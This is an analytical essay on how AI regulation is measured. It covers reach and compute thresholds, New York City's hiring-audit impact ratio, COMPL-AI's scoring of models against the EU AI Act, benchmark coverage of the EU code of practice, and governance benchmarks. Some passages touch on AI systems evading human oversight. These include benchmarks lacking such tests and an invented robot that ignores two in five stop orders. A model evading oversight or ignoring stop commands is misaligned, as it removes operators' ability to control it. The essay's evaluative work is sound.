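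Neither compute nor capability measures how many people use a model. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises a JRC study, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, that proposes measuring this as "reach", the number of people who interact directly with a model. The researchers argue that a slightly biased or misleading model with unremarkable abilities can still do widespread damage if millions of people rely on it every day. Under their proposal, developers would report monthly user numbers to the Commission's AI Office, which would add them up across products and interfaces. Developers with only a few thousand users would be exempt, while models that reach millions could face additional oversight.

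This clearly improves content validity, since under the Act's recitals systemic risk increases with reach as well as capability. Most companies also already track the figures. Unlike compute, however, reach is known only after release. It also measures exposure rather than harm, so a harmless translation tool could have enormous reach. The researchers acknowledge that their proposal would cover more companies and require regulators to develop expertise in problems such as bias and misinformation. They say that extending the EU's oversight that far is partly a political decision.

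The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics prepared for the state's governor in June 2025, takes a similar view. It describes training compute as the most attractive threshold based on a model's cost, but advises lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes, such as risk evaluation results and a model's observed effects after release.

American thresholds have mostly been ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have started at 10^26, but the governor vetoed it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects other proposals from researchers and campaigners, ranging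 from 10^21 to 10^25. The highest of these figures is 100,000 times the lowest. This spread supports the complaint in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) that such thresholds are arbitrary and lack a scientific basis.

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. Revenue is a reasonable proxy for whether a company can afford to comply, and perhaps a loose one for how widely its models are used. It is a weaker proxy for danger than compute is, because a small company's model can be as capable as a large company's.

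## The impact ratio as a measure of hiring discrimination in New York City's law

New York City regulates software that helps employers choose between job applicants, such as tools that score CVs. It makes employers publish a number about their own hiring, whereas the EU uses training compute to decide which developers its strictest rules cover. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and they have posted a summary of the results online. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

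The auditor must calculate this number, called the impact ratio, for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with very unequal results as long as the employer publishes them. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The ratio and the four-fifths rule

For a tool that decides who advances, the calculation takes two steps:

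selection rate = applicants from the group who advance ÷ applicants from the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If 60% of men advance and 45% of women do, the ratio for women is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75.

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In one of the city's examples, a tool rates 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the 92 men, 50 (54.3%) score above the median, as do 34 (44.7%) of the 76 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

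The city based these calculations on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978 (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces federal law against job discrimination. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The rule was meant to help officials decide which employers to examine more closely. The EEOC itself has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The guidelines also let officials disregard a gap that exceeds the four-fifths threshold if it rests on small numbers, or act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant.

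Local Law 144 kept the impact ratio but dropped the 80% threshold and the judgment that went with it. Employers, auditors and researchers mostly still compare the published ratios with 0.8, because they have no other standard for a bad result.

### Why 0.92 can be worse than 0.75

The ratio compares people's chances of being selected. Comparing their chances of being rejected can give a very different impression:

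| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B | Rejected, A and B | B's rejection rate relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 40% and 55% | 1.4 times |
| 98% | 90% | 0.92 | 2% and 10% | 5 times |
| 2% | 1% | 0.50 | 98% and 99% | 1.01 times |

The tool in the second row comfortably passes the four-fifths rule but rejects members of group B five times as often as members of group A. That is a serious disparity if the tool is an early screen meant to remove only hopeless applications. The tool in the third row fails the rule badly over a gap of one percentage point, but having half the chance also matters for a job that very few people get. Neither selection rates nor rejection rates are the right comparison in general. But the law requires only a comparison of selection rates, which is least sensitive when a tool lets nearly everyone through. An employer could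 improve its ratio by having the tool reject fewer people and leaving the actual choice to a manager, whom nobody audits.

The scoring version can miss disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median. The ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 18 of them come from one group, the selection rates are 18% and 2%, and the ratio of those rates is 0.11. An earlier draft of the city's rule compared average scores. Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that neither averages nor medians reliably detect bias, because both can miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cutoff, since employers set their own.

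### Small groups

Ratios for small groups are very unreliable. In another of the city's examples, a tool screens the CVs of about 2,600 people, and the only one of the 23 ratios below 0.8 is that of Native American women, at 0.79. The tool selects seven of the 17 women in this group. If it selected one more, their ratio would be 0.90.

A small group can also distort every other group's impact ratio, because each ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest rate. In the culture-fit example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, their rate would have been 100%, and every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter.

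In small samples, even an even-handed tool will often produce a low ratio by chance. If it selects half of all applicants regardless of group, and 20 people from each of two groups apply, the ratio will be below 0.8 about 46% of the time. With 200 people in each group, this happens about 3% of the time. Small samples can also hide real disparities. If the true selection rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.70, samples of 20 per group will give a ratio of 0.8 or higher nearly a third of the time.

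The city lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and still report the group's numbers and selection rate. This removes some noise, but it also removes the ratios for the smallest minorities. In the CV example, the auditor could omit the ratio for Native American women, the only one below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of the ratios in their reports on these grounds, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Requiring a margin of error beside each ratio would have been better, because readers could then see both the result and how uncertain it is.

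### Unequal outcomes, unlawful discrimination or an unfair tool

Whether the impact ratio is valid depends on what people take it to measure. It measures unequal outcomes almost directly. Given enough applicants and complete records, a ratio of 0.75 means that one group advanced at three-quarters the rate of another.

The impact ratio is much weaker evidence of unlawful discrimination. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* sets out the American legal test for practices that are neutral on their face but affect groups differently. A plaintiff must first show a disparate effect, and the ratio helps with this step. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that does less harm. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 may therefore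 be lawful. A tool with a ratio of 0.92 may still be unlawful if, for instance, the employer designed it to reject people because of their race.

The ratio is an even weaker measure of whether the tool is fair. People disagree about what fairness is, as Jacobs and Wallach argued, and the ratio also ignores who is qualified. Suppose a job legally requires a nursing licence, which 60% of one group's applicants hold and 45% of another's. A tool that only checked licences would have a ratio of 0.75. Now suppose 100 people from each group apply for a different job, and half of each group are qualified. The tool selects 40 qualified people from group A but picks 40 people from group B at random, of whom about 20 are qualified. The ratio is a perfect 1.00, although a qualified applicant from group A has an 80% chance of advancing and one from group B has only a 40% chance.

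*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), which draws on experience of automating these audits, likewise concludes that equal ratios do not guarantee fairness. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that make decisions about people, examines the tool's own behaviour more directly by using invented profiles that differ only in the name. If the decision changes, the name must have caused it. An impact ratio cannot isolate the cause, because real groups of applicants differ in many respects. However, a name-swapping test can miss a tool that penalises something correlated with race, such as an address. The two kinds of evidence are best used together, as *AgentFairBench* also recommends.

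### What the data leave out

The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that screened out older or disabled applicants could have perfect ratios. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the law also leaves open whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The city forbids auditors to guess, so they leave these applicants out of the calculation and report only their number. In the city's CV example, 250 applicants were left out, and the tool selected 170 of the 390 recorded as Black, for a ratio of 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues propose calculating the lowest and highest ratios possible if all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640, or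 27%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If the tool selected all of them, the ratio would be 1.27.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, 83% of which had missing demographic data. In some, applicants with unknown demographics far outnumbered the rest. Where they could calculate bounds, 70% of the ratios might have been below 0.8, under an assumption they concede is extreme. If the applicants with unknown demographics had a similar mix of groups to the others, the figure would be 28%, which seems more realistic but is still high.

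Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. The first selects 50 of each. The second selects 50 men and 30 women, so its impact ratio is 0.60. Together they select 80 women and 100 men, which gives a pooled ratio of 0.80, and both may publish it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, and often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

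The city lets auditors use test data if they judge that there are too few real data for a statistically significant audit, and it sets no requirements for the quality of the test data. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the ratios contain no information about the tool.

### The case for a crude number

The best defence of the impact ratio is that employers can calculate it. A fairer measure would compare only qualified applicants, but nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The ratio needs only a record of who applied and who advanced. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* accepts this as a good reason for the city's choice, despite its criticisms. Auditors can also calculate the ratio without access to the vendor's code, and a common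 formula lets outsiders compare audits. Gerchick and colleagues could not have assembled their data set without one.

Auditors did not even apply the formula uniformly. By definition no impact ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the reference.

Wright and colleagues suggest that the law may help most before anything is published, by making employers measure their results and ask whether they need the tool. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. This is a reasonable defence of the law, but it doesn't make the ratio a measure of fairness. The argument for disclosure also depends on employers disclosing bad results as well as good ones.

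### Who publishes

Wright and colleagues examined how many employers published anything. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

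| | Employers | Published an audit | Posted the required notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a human's. Each employer judges this for itself, so two companies can use the same software and only one will need an audit, depending on how much weight each claims to give the result. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

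This discretion biases the published ratios, because employers with poor results have the most reason not to publish. A ratio of 0.6 does not violate Local Law 144, but publishing it gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not publishing at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer's lawyers may therefore reasonably advise against publishing.

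Suppose 100 employers use tools that the law covers, and 40 of them have a ratio below 0.8. If half of the other 60 publish their results but only a tenth of these 40 do, the public will see 30 ratios of 0.8 or above and four below. The share below 0.8 will appear to be about 12% when it is really 40%. The apparent share would fall further if more of the employers with low ratios stopped publishing, so an improvement over time might only reflect worse disclosure.

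The evidence that some employers withhold unfavorable audits is indirect but fairly strong. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer published ratios below 0.8 and later removed the report, but the researchers could not establish why.

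In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, which runs to November 2024, 53% of audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the previous finding because a full audit has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of full audits would contain at least one. The 53% is therefore not good evidence that half of the tools discriminate.

### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

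The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system ineffective in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of them never reached the department. The staff also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had reviewed, and found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one.

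Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published an audit. The comparison therefore shows how carefully the department read the audits, but provides no information about employers that published none. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. So few complaints reached the department that it was unlikely to find such evidence. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

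The law appears not to have changed in 2026. In their August survey of state and local rules on AI in employment, Cunningham and Witt (2026) singled out the Comptroller's audit as the development under Local Law 144. But the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells employers to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work, though it is too early to know how much of it will focus on hiring tools.

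The larger change is federal. On 9 June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the US Justice Department, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. This is partly an argument about targets, since an employer that fears a low ratio can raise it by considering race when it selects people. The guidelines also let employers justify a low ratio by showing that the selection method was related to the job, but that takes more work than raising the ratio.

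The federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. New York's formula would survive because the city wrote it into its own rule, but the 0.8 threshold would lose its main official source. Employers might then have slightly less reason to hide a low ratio. They would still have some reason, because liability for disparate impact will not disappear with the guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out.

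## Scoring AI systems against written rules

Unlike New York City's rule, most legal and ethical texts about AI contain no formula for a score. They require, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy or sufficient transparency, and someone else has to decide what to measure. Several groups of researchers have tried to turn such texts into numerical scores of how well an AI system meets their requirements.

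The most detailed attempt is COMPL-AI, a set of tests for large language models. The Swiss university ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released it in October 2024. INSAIT (2024) announced it as the first "compliance-centered evaluation" of public generative AI models under the EU AI Act.

### From Article 13 to a score of 0.84

The EU AI Act's preamble sets out six ethical principles, including transparency and fairness. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) sorted the Act's legal duties under these principles, translated the duties into technical requirements, and chose existing benchmarks for each requirement. Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. They used simple averages to combine these into scores for each requirement, each principle and the model as a whole.

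The "interpretability" requirement, for example, comes from Article 13. High-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in education, must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Guldimann and colleagues found no method that could do this for large language models at a realistic scale, so they instead measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident in its answers is right about 80% of the time.

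COMPL-AI tests calibration in two ways. In the first, the model answers trivia questions and then assesses whether its answers were correct. In the second, the model chooses the film title that matches a row of emoji, and the software compares the probabilities the model gave to the titles with how often it was right.

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If it gets 45 of the first 60 right, its accuracy is 75% and the gap is 15 percentage points. If it gets 24 of the other 40 right, its accuracy is 60% and there is no gap. The weighted average gap is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.09 and the score is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

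OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did better than that:

| Step | What it covers | GPT-4 Turbo's score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Article 13: users can interpret the output | none |
| Benchmarks | Calibration on trivia and on emoji film titles | 1.00 and 0.95 |
| Requirement | Interpretability, the average of the two benchmarks | 0.98 |
| Principle | Transparency, the average of interpretability (0.98), capabilities (0.89), disclosure of being an AI (0.97) and traceability (0.00) | 0.71 |
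| Overall | The average of five principles | 0.84 |

The arithmetic is easy to follow, but calibration is a weak measure of whether people can interpret a model's output. A teacher deciding whether to accept a model's mark for an essay needs to know what the mark was based on, and calibration only shows how far to trust the model on average. A model that was 50% confident in every answer and right half the time would get a perfect score, even if nobody could interpret anything it did. Guldimann and colleagues accept that calibration leaves out parts of interpretability, but the score's label doesn't reflect that.

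The two calibration tests agree fairly well. Across the 11 models tested on both, the rank correlation is about 0.65, although Mistral-7B ranks third on one and tenth on the other. This is convergent evidence that both tests measure calibration, but not that either measures interpretability, because COMPL-AI has no independent measure of interpretability to compare them with.

COMPL-AI's disclosure score covers only the model, but the legal duty applies to the whole product. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. COMPL-AI scores a model on how often it denies being human in response to 74 questions such as "Can you verify your human status?" Yi-34B scored only 0.36, but a company using it could presumably still meet the duty with a clear notice above the chat window.

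### What goes into the average

Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models, whose overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. GPT-4 Turbo came first and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus second, with 0.82. The researchers couldn't run the interpretability tests on Claude 3 Opus, so they left that requirement out of its average. If it had matched GPT-4 Turbo's interpretability score of 0.98, the two models would have tied at 0.84.

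Much else is missing for every model. Of the 18 technical requirements that Guldimann and colleagues describe, only 11 produced scores:

- Corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results, has no agreed technical definition or benchmark.
- Explainability has no adequate tools, because the explanations that models give for their answers are often unreliable.
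- The tests of training data need data that the developers had not released.
- The remaining four requirements call for summaries, descriptions or energy figures instead of a test.

Guldimann and colleagues set no technical requirements for the Act's first principle, human agency and oversight, because they consider it a matter of how people use a system. The average skips anything without a score, so an overall score of 0.84 does not measure whether a person can oversee the system, which is arguably the most important safeguard in the Act.

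Some of the tests that did produce scores barely distinguish between models. All 12 models scored 1.00 on privacy and at least 0.98 on copyright. The privacy test gives the model a person's name from a public data set and checks whether it produces their email address. The researchers didn't know whether most of the models had been trained on that data set, and they describe both benchmarks as "largely ineffective". Yet privacy and copyright are the only scored requirements under one of the five principles, so together they add about 0.20 to every model's overall score.

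Guldimann and colleagues weight the principles equally because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. This gives the individual requirements unequal weights. Harmful content makes up 20% of the overall score because it is the only scored requirement under its principle, while interpretability is one of four under its principle and makes up 5%. The researchers also report a plain average of all the scored requirements, which lowers GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.81 and reverses the order of Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B.

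Averages also hide disagreement between tests of the same requirement. Mistral-7B and Claude 3 Opus both score 0.51 for fairness. Mistral-7B scored 1.00 for predicting people's incomes without favouring either sex and 0.02 for recommending the same films to different groups, while Claude 3 Opus scored 0.82 and 0.19. The perfect score is hard to interpret because the income test ignores accuracy, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would also get 1.00.

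Guldimann and colleagues say that they did not aim to rank models and that they can't turn scores into statements about compliance until official standards exist. They still conclude that none of the 12 models fully complied with the Act. Their main reason is that developers disclosed too little about training, which one can establish without a benchmark.

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI are developing a second version of *COMPL-AI*. According to the project's page, they are replacing old tests with harder ones and have changed how they run others, so scores from the two versions are not comparable even on the same benchmark. The interpretability score still comes from the same two calibration tests. The current list has no tests for privacy, copyright or traceability. The first version defined traceability as having a hidden watermark in the model's text, and every model scored zero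 on it. Dropping that requirement alone would raise GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score from 0.71 to 0.95.

### How much of the EU's code existing tests cover

COMPL-AI's developers also plan to cover the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), model developers can follow this voluntary code to meet their duties under the Act or demonstrate compliance in another way. For models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute, the code lists 13 capabilities to consider, such as carrying out cyberattacks. It also lists nine propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as making up facts.

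*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction from COMPL-AI. It starts with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and classifies each by which items on the code's list it tests. In their own reports, developers often use five of the benchmarks, including MMLU, a general knowledge test that supplied 59% of the questions. The sixth is Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions.

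There were too many questions to label by hand, so experts labelled a sample of 597 and the researchers chose the language model that agreed best with the experts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It then labelled the whole collection.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to make up facts and 31.2% tested unreliable performance. One question can count towards several items, so the shares for all items add up to more than 100%. Only 31 questions concerned cyberattacks, 17 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five autonomy. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

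Prandi and colleagues also grouped the items under the code's four main risks. The code doesn't say which items belong to which risk, so they decided this themselves.

| Risk | Questions | Share of all questions | Largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | Making up facts (104,640) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | Using capabilities harmfully (1,857) |
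| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment with human intent (813) |

The 88% for manipulation is misleading. The judge counted almost any factual question as a test of making up facts, since a model might answer it wrongly. The researchers then counted making up facts as part of manipulation, so a question about the date of a battle could count towards the 88%. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. By that measure, the benchmarks cover manipulation about as poorly as the other three risks.

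The figure for weapons is probably too high as well. The judge decided that 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam test a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and that exactly the same number test for making up facts. The exam consists of difficult academic questions, so a labelling error seems much more likely than Prandi and colleagues' explanation that the exam is ahead of its time. The validation sample included only 30 questions from this benchmark, so good agreement on the rest of the sample could easily have hidden such an error.

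The zeros are more convincing, because it is hard to see how a multiple-choice exam could test whether a model evades oversight. But they apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues didn't analyse SecureBio, a biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, although it appears in their survey of developers' reports. They also acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential tests from outside evaluators. Their study therefore shows that a developer can't use the standard exams to demonstrate compliance, but not that nobody tests for the more serious risks.

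### Three other designs

Prandi and colleagues advise regulators to combine benchmarks with other evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The programme's Contextual Robustness Index combines model testing, red teaming (in which people try to make the system fail) and testing with ordinary users.

This is a clear improvement in content validity over benchmarks alone, because each method can find failures that the others miss. Suppose a recipe assistant that must warn people about allergens omits the warning in 2% of scripted tests, 30% of red-team conversations and 8% of conversations with ordinary users. The 30% rate is relevant if someone wants to cause harm, and the 8% rate is the best guide to everyday use. The average of the three rates, about 13%, describes neither situation. An index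 like NIST's is therefore most informative when it reports the separate results beside the combined one.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. "Governance" here means whether the operator's rules hold while the system is running, which has little to do with how a company or country is governed. The benchmark's seven dimensions include whether a robot uses unauthorised functions, whether it recovers safely from failures, how quickly a human can override it, and whether it keeps a complete record of its actions.

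EmbodiedGovBench adds weighted violation rates into governance scores. An invented example with three types of violation shows the danger:

| Violation | Weight | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters a forbidden area | 40% | 1% | 10% |
| Leaves a gap in its records | 40% | 1% | 10% |
| Ignores an order to stop | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| Weighted violation rate | | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Governance score | | 91.2 | 91.0 |

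Robot A scores slightly higher even though it ignores two in every five orders to stop, because its good results on the first two rows offset this failure. Setting a maximum permitted rate for each violation would prevent this, as would publishing the rates separately. Separate rates would fit Qin and colleagues' own view that governance has several dimensions and that its failures are not all equivalent.

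The weighted sum also ignores how many trials each rate is based on. If the testers gave Robot A only five orders to stop, its 40% rate comes from two failures, and one fewer would have raised its score to 95.2. And a robot that never moved would commit few violations, so the score should be read alongside a measure of useful work.

The third design scores guidance instead of AI systems. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published guidance in 2025 with ten requirements for AI that affects children. Meng (2026), in *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres*, divided it into 353 sentences and scored each from 1 to 5 for gaps in evidence, mechanism (how a risk leads to harm and what would prevent it), governance arrangements and indicators. The overall score gives the four equal weight:

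gap score = 0.25 × evidence + 0.25 × mechanism + 0.25 × governance + 0.25 × indicators

A higher score means a larger gap. Three automatic coders scored the sentences and agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients between 0.93 and 1.00. But all three were sets of rules that differed only in strictness, so a large amount of agreement was inevitable. Their high reliability therefore adds almost nothing to the score's validity.

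To check validity, Meng compared the scores with how often three other documents, including the EU AI Act, mention auditing, evaluation, documentation or accountability in connection with each of the ten requirements. The gap score correlated with this frequency at 0.395. A separate score for "readiness", or how easily organisations could put a requirement into practice, correlated at 0.214.

With only ten data points, correlations of this size often occur by chance. A standard test converts a correlation r between n pairs into a statistic called t:

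t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

With ten pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.63 in either direction (t = 2.306) to be distinguishable from chance at the 5% level. The gap score's correlation with the outside signal is 0.395, which gives a t of only 1.22. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 26% of the time. For a correlation of 0.214, the figure is about 55%. The data are compatible with a true correlation for the gap score from about −0.3 to 0.8.

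Meng rightly calls the correlations weak and exploratory. It is also unclear which direction to expect. If other rulebooks cover the auditing of a requirement at length, one might expect a smaller gap, which would make the correlation negative. A validity test needs a prediction like this in advance, as Cronbach and Meehl argued, because otherwise any result can seem encouraging.

The ranking of the ten requirements also depends heavily on the weights. Meng replaced the equal weights with 5,000 random sets and compared each new ranking with the original. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings, averaged 0.559, meaning that about ten of the 45 pairs of requirements typically changed order. Meng describes the stability as moderate or better, but a children's agency using the ranking to decide what to fix first could reach quite different decisions under equally defensible weights.

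### Measuring compliance and measuring safety

A score based on a written rule can fail in two ways. It may measure something other than what the rule requires, as when COMPL-AI scores the duty to make output interpretable by testing a model's confidence about film titles. Or it may measure compliance accurately when the rule protects nobody. A New York employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.40 for its hiring tool on time complies fully with Local Law 144's duty to publish, so a compliance score of 100% would be correct even though the applicants the tool rejects would be no better off.

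If a score doesn't track the rule, researchers can design a better test. If the rule doesn't protect anyone, a better test won't help, and lawmakers have to change the rule. To find out whether a score tracks a rule, researchers can compare it with the decisions of regulators or courts about the same systems. To find out whether the rule protects people, they have to compare the harm that compliant and non-compliant systems cause. Guldimann and colleagues could make neither comparison in 2024, when nobody was yet enforcing the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Now that the Commission can fine developers, its decisions should eventually make the first comparison possible.

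*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes using a language model to grade each recommendation that an AI system gives a professional. The model would give one score for whether the recommendation follows the applicable policy and another for whether evidence supports the reasons given. In one hypothetical case, an AI advises a bank to reject a mortgage application because the applicant has a short employment history. The advice follows the bank's lending policy, so it scores well on policy, but it scores badly on evidence because research in the example shows that a short employment history is a weak predictor of default once income stability is taken into account.

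When Tempest-Walters applied the method to a published set of conversations between experts and AI systems, the policy score and the evidence score diverged in 51% of the outputs. The policy score grades the conclusion and the evidence score grades the reasons, so they would sometimes differ even under an excellent policy, and the result doesn't mean that half of the policies were bad. Tempest-Walters expects compliance to generally go with better outcomes, because policies are supposed to distil good practice, but notes that this can fail when a policy is out of date. Testing the scores against real outcomes is a later stage of the project.

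### The case for a testable reading

Regulators can reply that they have little choice. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state-of-the-art", so somebody has to decide what those are. If nobody does, each developer will choose the interpretation that suits it, and a regulator that wants to impose a fine will have trouble showing what the developer should have done. Tech Monitor reported that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, publicly welcomed COMPL-AI when it appeared.

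A strong argument for writing tests, even imperfect ones, is that people can criticise them more specifically than a vague duty with no published interpretation. COMPL-AI, for example, links its scores to specific passages of the Act, so an outsider can trace its 0.98 for interpretability back to emoji and trivia questions and object to that step.

Other fields also base decisions on crude thresholds. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, give the example of body mass index, which doctors calculate from height and weight. Thresholds of 25 and 30 define "overweight" and "obese" and guide treatment. Banks score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the cutoff for a loan as the economy changes. Engin and Hand want AI regulators to keep categories, because decisions require them, but likewise to adjust the thresholds as evidence accumulates.

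The comparison with medicine and lending supports testable rules more than it supports COMPL-AI's overall score. Doctors have decades of data on weight and disease, and banks find out which borrowers default, so both can check whether a threshold is in the right place. Nobody has comparable data on what happens to people when a model scores 0.84 rather than 0.74. Engin and Hand also point out that the same language model may be harmless for creative writing but need strict oversight in medical diagnosis, which is hard to reconcile with one compliance score per model.

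The need for testable duties justifies publishing a score for each requirement, but not averaging the scores. To find out whether a hospital's staff can interpret a diagnostic tool, a regulator could look at the tool's calibration, labelled as calibration, and then give the staff cases in which the tool is wrong to see whether they notice.

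## Refusal scores read as a measure of model safety

COMPL-AI scores a model against an entire law, but the most common safety scores for language models are narrower and consist mostly of refusal rates. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced a public leaderboard that runs five existing benchmarks on each model and averages the results into one score. They wanted a common standard because developers were choosing their own tests. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024. The leaderboard grew from 24 models to 87 by June 2026, and its scores have also been used in grading AI companies.

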